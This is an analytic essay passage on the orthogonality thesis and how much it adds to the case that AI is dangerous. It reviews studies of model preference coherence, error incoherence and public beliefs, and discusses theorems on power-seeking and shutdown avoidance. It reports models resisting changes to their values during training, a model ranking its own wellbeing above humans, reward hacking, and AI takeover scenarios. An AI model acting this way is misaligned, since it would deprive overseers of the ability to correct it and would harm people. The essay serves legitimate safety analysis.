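Mazeika and colleagues found that a utility function explained the choices of more capable models better. Circular preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, appeared in less than 1% of the sampled sets of three options for the largest models. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-rated option more than 60% of the time.

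More capable models also had more similar preferences, which counts against the view that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated in existing AIs. This may not support the convergence claim, though, because Mazeika's team suspect a simpler cause, which is that developers train large models on much of the same text. More capable models would learn that text more accurately, including its mistakes, and so become more alike. The fine-tuning experiments fit this explanation, since different training gave models different values while leaving their ability nearly unchanged.

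The shared preferences were not reliably good. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and one life in Japan as much as about ten in the United States. But larger models were less favourable to outcomes in which an AI gained power by coercion. The study gives some support to the idea that values change with ability, but little to the idea that they become good.

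Larger models were also more opposed to future reversals of their strongest preferences, as the theory of goal preservation predicts. But they only stated a preference, and the team don't claim that the models resisted anything. In other experiments, some models have acted to prevent training from changing their values.

### Do more capable models make more consistent mistakes?

A paperclip maximiser needs to pursue the same goal over thousands of decisions, which is harder than choosing consistently between a parrot and a painting. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated whether models fail by steadily doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They split a model's error into two parts and measured the share that comes from inconsistency:

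$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}\qquad\text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Suppose one kitchen scale always reads 3 grams too high. Its squared bias is 9 and its variance is 0. Another reads 3 grams too high half the time and 3 grams too low the other half, so its bias is 0 and its variance is 9. The scales are equally inaccurate, but the steady one has an incoherence of 0 and the erratic one an incoherence of 1.

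The team usually collected at least 30 attempts at each question or task, covering science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more erratic their mistakes became. This held even when the team compared long and short attempts at the same question. Larger models in one family made more consistent mistakes on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their mistakes were at least as erratic as those of smaller models, though that trend was noisy.

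In a further test, Hägele and colleagues trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. From these tests, the team expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

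That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data, which come mostly from tasks with a known right answer. Someone who gives a different wrong answer to a chemistry question each time may still have stable values. The team also acknowledge that bias could come to dominate if developers rewarded the wrong thing, as happened with the boat program, which consistently drove in circles. Inconsistency can also be reduced, for example by averaging the answers from ten attempts, which cuts the variance to a tenth. But an AI acting in the world often can't undo its earlier attempts.

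Hägele's study is compatible with the finding that preferences become more coherent with scale, because it looked at long chains of reasoning, while Mazeika's team mostly asked for one-letter answers. It also doesn't show that values and ability are learned together. If anything, it shows that today's models, most of which weren't designed to pursue one final goal, sometimes don't pursue any goal steadily. A system like that has no clear position on Bostrom's goal axis, so we can't learn much from it about which positions are possible.

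### The evolutionary argument

Heylighen thinks that a machine with a single fixed goal couldn't become very intelligent in the first place. His reason is the frame problem, which is the difficulty of deciding what to think about when almost anything might matter. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which gives

$$30^{60}\approx 4\times10^{88}$$

possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world offers far more. A machine that wanted to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider termites, rust, sunspots and nesting birds, and then all the ways in which its remedies might interfere with each other.

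Animals don't have to search through all the possibilities before they act, because evolution has given them many partly independent values that direct their attention. Thirst makes an animal notice water, and a bitter taste makes it spit out a poisonous berry. Heylighen argues that language models avoid this search too, because they pick up values from human text that steer them towards sensible next steps. If designers forced a model to optimize only one utility function, it would have to search through all the possibilities again.

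But chess programs have beaten every human for years with the single goal of winning. They don't examine every sequence, because they can tell which moves are worth examining. A paperclip maximiser would likewise need a sense of what is relevant to paperclips, and that sense needn't be humane. Heylighen answers that such short cuts tend to work only for one type of problem. That may be so, but Dung leaves open whether training for a single reward could produce more general ones. The number of possibilities would also be a problem for a machine that maximised human happiness, so the argument counts against rigid maximising of any kind more than against strange goals. Dennis points out that machines needn't be maximisers. A machine with the goal of making paperclips could settle for a good enough plan.

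Heylighen also says that a language model asked to design a paperclip factory has no chance of suggesting human flesh as a raw material. That is too strong, since experiments on emergent misalignment found that training on a few thousand flawed programs was enough to make a model recommend eradicating humans. His claim that AI lacks the drive to survive and dominate that evolution gave to animals is more plausible. But a paperclip maximiser wouldn't need that drive, and he accepts that AI systems take on the values of their designers and users, so different designers could give them different values.

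### Is independence too expensive?

In *orthogonality is expensive*, Millidge distinguishes orthogonality in design, which means that people could build an AI for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, which means that a single AI could switch between arbitrary goals while operating. The island planner is orthogonal at runtime because we can change its utility function without changing the rest of it.

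Many real systems don't work like this because planning everything afresh is slow. Reinforcement learning often produces a system that goes straight from a situation to an action, and some systems learn only the facts that matter for their reward. A bus driver who knows her route can drive it quickly without a map, but her habits are no use if the company sends her to another city. A driver with a map of the whole country could go anywhere, but she would have to carry the map and plan every journey. Millidge concludes that we shouldn't expect goals and intelligence to be completely separate by default, and that most systems will fall somewhere between the two drivers.

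Millidge is probably right about that, and it explains why the boat program's skill might not transfer to racing. But commenters pointed out that the orthogonality thesis is about design. Millidge accepted the point and said he needed a better name for his subject, perhaps "well factoredness". His argument even suggests that a dedicated paperclip machine would be easier to build than one that could switch to other goals, since it could skip everything irrelevant to paperclips, and the same would apply to a machine dedicated to a kind goal.

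One commenter instead concluded that the goals easiest to give a system depend on what it learned to do. Friendly human values would be easy to instill in a system trained to chat, while power-seeking would be easier to instill in one trained to win long strategic games. Ability and values would then be correlated in practice, but the correlation would vary with the kind of ability.

### The obliqueness thesis

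Jessica Taylor, in *the obliqueness thesis*, rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and the view that agents converge on the same goals as they become more intelligent. On her view, minds don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve and values that stay fixed, and becoming more intelligent tends to change an agent's values without making all agents agree.

One of her arguments is that unintelligent agents tend to have inconsistent preferences, which people can exploit for money, so highly intelligent agents will tend towards consistent ones. Intelligence and values therefore aren't fully independent. The results from Mazeika's team fit this well. But consistency restricts the form of an agent's preferences far more than their content, since an agent that ranks every outcome by the number of paperclips is perfectly consistent.

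Another argument is that an agent's choices don't reveal where its beliefs end and its values begin. If we multiply the probability of each state of the world $w$ by some number $k_w$, and divide the utility of an action $a$ in that state by the same number, the action's expected utility doesn't change:

$$\sum_w P(w)\,U(a,w)=\sum_w \big[k_w P(w)\big]\left[\frac{U(a,w)}{k_w}\right]$$

For example, one market trader thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and cares twice as much about sales on wet days as on dry days. Her neighbour thinks the chance of rain is two-thirds and cares equally about all sales. Both give wet days twice the weight of dry ones, so they will stock the same goods. Taylor infers that if intelligence changes beliefs, it probably changes values too.

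The inference is weak because, if the traders kept records and found that it rained on half of all days, the neighbour would have to change her forecast, but her rival would have no reason to change what she cared about. Taylor anticipates this kind of objection and considers the argument weaker than the one from consistency, though she doubts that anyone can cleanly separate beliefs that change on reflection from those that don't.

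Taylor also argues that intelligent agents come to describe the world in new terms, and that their old values may not carry over into those terms. Totschnig makes a similar point about phlogiston. Taylor adds that paperclips seem most natural as a goal for minds at about the human level, and might look like an arbitrary category to a mind that thought in terms of fundamental physics. If so, a paperclip goal would take extra work to maintain, contrary to the strong form. That would make a superintelligent paperclip maximiser less likely or slightly less efficient, but a machine could still do the work.

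Taylor says the weak form, that such an agent could exist, is "in doubt", but she doesn't claim to refute it. She is more interested in forecasting which minds will exist. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, replied that Taylor's practical position is much closer to Yudkowsky's than to the view that all superintelligences will agree, since she still expects them to end up with different values.

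Taylor guesses, "very intuitively and roughly", that intelligence and values are only 3 degrees apart, a far smaller angle than Aaronson seems to have in mind. She admits it is unclear what question she is answering with that number. If we read the angle as a correlation, it comes to .999. That is hard to reconcile with language models whose values changed while their test scores stayed nearly the same.

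## How much does the thesis add to the case that AI is dangerous?

Someone could accept the orthogonality thesis and still expect AI to turn out well. They might think that a superintelligence that wanted only paperclips is possible but nobody will ever build one, or that anyone who built one could easily switch it off. The case that AI is dangerous needs several further claims, each with its own evidence.

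### From a possible mind to a catastrophe

The usual argument has four links:

1. A superintelligence could have goals that are bad for people.
2. A superintelligence that people actually build is likely to have such goals.
3. Those goals would lead it to seek power over people.
4. It would succeed.

The orthogonality thesis supplies only the first link in the argument. The second depends on how people build AI, including what they reward and how well they can check the result. The third depends on what the AI wants and what it would have to risk to gain power, and the fourth on how capable it is compared with the people and machines that might stop it. Tarsney divides the argument in much the same way. He separates orthogonality from a premise about alignment, the task of making AIs want what people want them to want. This premise is that alignment is hard, or at least that it's hard to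 be sure of success before the AI is in use. He doesn't defend either orthogonality or the alignment premise.

A calculation with made-up probabilities shows how much depends on the later links. Let $p_1$ be the probability of the first link, and let each later $p$ be the probability of its link if the earlier ones hold. The probability of a catastrophe by this route is then

$$P=p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4$$

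Here are three imaginary people who are all certain that the thesis is true.

| Link | Worried | Undecided | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It could have bad goals | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The one we build does | 80% | 30% | 5% |
| It seeks power over people | 90% | 50% | 40% |
| It succeeds | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| All four | 50% | 6% | 0.2% |

They agree completely about the thesis, but the worried person's final figure is about 250 times the relaxed person's. (Even 0.2% would be a large risk to take with everyone's lives.)

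The thesis matters most to someone who is sure it's false. If every superintelligence had to be benevolent, $p_1$ would be 0, and so would the final figure, whatever the other three probabilities were. An argument for the thesis removes that person's reason for feeling safe. Once they have accepted it, further arguments for it can't raise the final figure. We also don't need the thesis if we have good evidence for the second link, because anything that is likely must also be possible.

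### Possible or likely?

Some critics complain that people who worry about AI blur the first two links. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses them of a motte-and-bailey argument, making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The modest claim is that a highly intelligent AI could have almost any goal. The bolder claims are that there is a substantial chance of an unfriendly AI, and that intelligence and goals are almost unrelated, so a friendly AI would be a fluke. This complaint is about moving from "could" to "will probably", whereas Müller and Cannon thought the argument for danger relied on two meanings of "intelligence".

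The essay takes some of its evidence from Armstrong's paper, which first says that intelligent agents with more or less any goal "can exist" and later that intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on goals. The essay says the second phrase naturally suggests that a clever agent is about equally likely to have any goal, though it adds that Armstrong probably didn't mean this. A commenter replies that little "constraint" doesn't imply equal likelihood, which seems right. For example, English law puts very little constraint on what parents name a baby, but far more babies are named Olivia than Persephone.

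The essay also objects to Armstrong's conclusion that we "cannot rely on the agent being moral just because it is superintelligent". People rely on many things that aren't certain, so the author reads this as a claim about practical risk, which arguments about mere possibility can't support. But Armstrong could mean that intelligence alone doesn't give us the assurance we need. That reading fits his remark that the thesis is mainly a warning for designers, who will have to work carefully to give an AI the goals they value.

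The complaint is stronger against some later writers. According to the essay, David Denkenberger and colleagues call an AI's goals "essentially arbitrary" in a paper and cite Bostrom in support. Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety, asked why, without a specific reason, we should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space of goals. One such reason is that programmers want to hit it. A commenter borrows an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who points out that cars could in principle have any goals, but that we can infer almost nothing from this about the goals they will have.

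The essay's author also ran two informal polls. In one, 14 of 16 people thought the thesis implied no relationship between intelligence and goals, or only an extremely weak one. In the other, worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The polls were too small to show how common the confusion is, and the wording affected the answers.

Defenders reply in the comments that the modest claim is the real thesis. They say it is meant to rebut the belief that a sufficiently intelligent AI will be benevolent, and that the case for danger also needs other arguments. One such argument is that a system often learns to exploit a flawed measure of success, as the boat-racing program did. Another is that training may give a system a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. One defender doubts that anyone treats the thesis as the main reason for concern, but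 another reader then says they had thought it was the main reason until they read the essay.

The commenters also disagreed about a message from Yudkowsky to the economist Bryan Caplan. In it, Yudkowsky lists orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the chance that AI will gain abilities very quickly, and concludes that unfriendly AI is a critical problem. A critic objected that alignment could still be easy even if all this were true. Someone pointed out that Yudkowsky next gives "further reasons" why the problem might be hard, and the critic admitted missing them.

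Yudkowsky therefore didn't argue directly from possibility to likelihood. But he also wrote in his message that AI "by default" does things we regard as harmful, and people understand "default" differently. One commenter took it to mean that a randomly chosen AI would probably have bad goals. Another used it to mean that AI will go wrong if developers carry on as they are. The first claim could be true and the second false, just as a random key probably won't open your front door but you can easily get in with your own.

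Supporting the second link requires evidence about what developers do and what their methods produce. The experiments on language models show that training can instil good values or bad ones, sometimes by accident. The essay suggests some reasons for optimism. Giving an AI goals that suit people may be about as easy as giving it any others, and nearly all developers would prefer to do so. They might also build AIs that perform limited services instead of pursuing a goal without limit.

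### Do people expect clever machines to be good?

One critic in the comments thought the thesis almost trivial, because no sane person would say that a superintelligence couldn't have bad goals. Armstrong thought the belief that it couldn't was surprisingly common, and there is now some evidence about how ordinary people think about this.

Myers and Everett's *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports nine studies with about 3,900 people. In one, 695 people in the UK read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom, whose intelligence or morality experts had rated as extremely high or very low. People who read that OmegaAI was highly intelligent also expected it to be more moral, and the same was true for Tom.

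Some participants might have thought of wisdom as part of intelligence, so in later studies Myers and Everett told people to think only of the ability to achieve goals, whatever the goals were. This is close to Bostrom's sense of intelligence. They also divided morality into moral competence and moral motivation. Competence meant knowing what people consider wrong, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an action was right or wrong. Motivation meant wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair.

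In one of these studies, 362 people rated either Tom or OmegaAI before and after a breakthrough that raised his or its intelligence from very low to superhuman. The table shows roughly how much the average ratings changed on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Change for Tom | Change for OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Moral motivation | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.2 | +2.0 |
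| Dangerousness | +0.5 | −0.4 |

It is reasonable to expect the machine's moral competence to rise, since a cleverer machine should be better at predicting what people will condemn. But people also expected it to care more about others, although the breakthrough had improved only its ability to reach its goals. They expected a bigger change of this kind in the machine than in the man. The change in Tom's trustworthiness was not statistically significant, and the evidence that people thought OmegaAI less dangerous was weak.

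In the last study, another 365 people said directly how they thought the breakthrough would change Tom or OmegaAI. On average, they expected both to become more morally motivated and more trustworthy, but also more dangerous, perhaps because even a well-meaning machine can do more damage if it is more capable.

Part of the effect may arise because a machine with very low intelligence seems as unable to care about anything as a toaster. People could therefore give more intelligent machines higher ratings without thinking that extra intelligence makes an already clever machine kinder. The studies also measured what people expected of imaginary agents from written descriptions, and the participants were mainly British.

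A more important limit is that the thesis contradicts only the claim that intelligence guarantees good morals, not the weaker expectation that it improves them. Myers and Everett acknowledge that the thesis allows for a correlation, and they cite evidence that more capable AI systems now in use tend to agree better with human moral judgements. They credit this mostly to developers' efforts to make the systems safe. People who expect smarter AI to be more moral may therefore be roughly right about today's systems, but for the wrong reason. If they credit intelligence for the improvement, they may see less need for safety work, and they may trust a powerful model whose developers skipped it. Armstrong's warning is useful to these people even if few of them would say that a bad superintelligence is impossible.

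### Would bad goals lead to a search for power?

The third link usually relies on instrumental convergence. Tarsney tries to make the idea precise by treating power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities for those outcomes, that an agent can bring about. An agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to prefer a position that lets it do everything another position does and more. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so it may be impossible to say which option gives more power.

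A prize draw for one of ten holidays shows the difficulty. Ticket A lets you remove one destination, leaving an equal chance of each of the other nine. Ticket B lets you make one destination three times as likely as each of the others. The table shows each traveller's chance of winning a holiday they would enjoy.

| Traveller | Ticket A | Ticket B |
|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy every destination but one | 100% | 92% |
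| Would enjoy only one destination | 11% | 25% |

The first traveller should take ticket A and the second ticket B. We can't predict the choice of a traveller we know nothing about, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power would solve this problem. The problem disappears if an agent can get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no other position could serve its goals better, whatever they were. Near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive, though an agent might still decline to pursue it if the attempt was too risky or if its prospects were already very good.

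In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what it means for an action to promote a goal. If it means making the goal more likely to be achieved, we have to say more likely than what. Sharadin argues that we should always compare the action with a particular alternative. For example, almost whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it if he cooks and eats people than if he cooks and eats poison. This gives him a reason to eat people rather than poison, but it doesn't make him a danger to his neighbours unless those are his only options.

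Similarly, almost any AI would do better with enormous resources than with none. Sharadin thinks this is no cause for alarm, because an AI would rarely have to choose between enormous resources and none, and people could prevent that choice by giving every AI a basic income. It would be more alarming if enormous resources were always better than moderate ones, but for many goals they aren't. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop right now can buy it as easily with $1 as with $1 million.

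An agent that maximises its chance of getting the gum might still want $2 in case the price had gone up, then a spare wallet, and then control of the shop. Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips keeps acquiring resources for a similar reason. Sharadin answers, as Gallow does about becoming a billionaire, that trying to get more takes time and can go wrong, even when having more would help. He also applies this to goals without an upper limit, such as calculating the digits of pi.

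This answer is weaker for a superintelligence that could gain enormous resources quickly and safely. Sharadin also argues that nobody has shown that most possible goals are unlimited. That counts against the claim that almost any superintelligence would be dangerous, but developers don't choose goals at random, and a company might well build an AI to make as much profit as it can.

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AIs will tend to seek power. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the proofs don't establish enough to support the case that AI is dangerous. He separates the claim that power would help many agents from the claim that many agents would pursue it, and from the further claim that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. For example, he says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but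 he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

One of the theorems, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, concerns an agent that can enter one of two rooms or shut down. From a room it can go on to other states, but if it shuts down it stays in a single state forever. The theorem implies that most ways of assigning rewards to the states favour staying on, roughly because the agent can then reach more states. Thorstad imagines adding a region called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave once it enters. Inside, it can move freely among a huge number of states, and in each one it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. By the same reasoning, most ways of assigning rewards favour entering Dreamland.

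If a clever agent would see that all these states are much the same, counting them is a poor way to predict what it will do, and the argument that it will avoid shutdown loses its support. If the agent would go to Dreamland anyway, we could make it harmless by telling it about Dreamland. Thorstad similarly points out that a decent person isn't likely to hurt an old lady just because there are more ways to hurt her than to help her.

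An older theorem, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, shows that an agent will strip resources from any region it doesn't care about if it can use them better elsewhere. It will also strip a region it does care about if the gain is large enough. Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising, and compares it to grinding up coffee beans every morning because he cares little about their welfare. He adds that designers could make the agent care a great deal about the region where people live.

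That last objection, like the examples of the bank and the old lady, works only if the AI has some decent values, so it leads back to the second link. A paperclip maximiser has no scruples about robbing banks, and alignment researchers are trying to find out whether designers can make an AI care about people. Thorstad's criticisms show that these theorems don't prove that AIs in general will seek catastrophic amounts of power, but they don't show that an AI with a bad, unlimited goal would leave us alone.

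### Would it succeed?

An AI that seeks power may not get it, and even if it does, the result might not be a disaster for everyone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings. Each has absolute power over the pizza without taking any from the others. People would probably lose power to an AI only if it wanted something different from what they wanted and wouldn't defer to them.

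Even then, people could lose power in different ways. Thorstad cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three: AIs could have illegitimate power over people, people could lose the ability to build good lives, or people could lose their influence over the future of civilisation. Bales argues that many kinds of disempowerment wouldn't be existential catastrophes. People who lived well without a say in the future would have lost something important, but they would be far better off than the people on the stripped island.

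The fourth link also affects the third. An AI that expects other machines, governments and companies to defeat it has less reason to try to take over, even if it wants power. Better computer security and a reliable way to shut the AI down could therefore make an attempt less likely, as well as less likely to succeed. These precautions are useful whether or not the orthogonality thesis is true, since a machine with good values could still make a terrible mistake.
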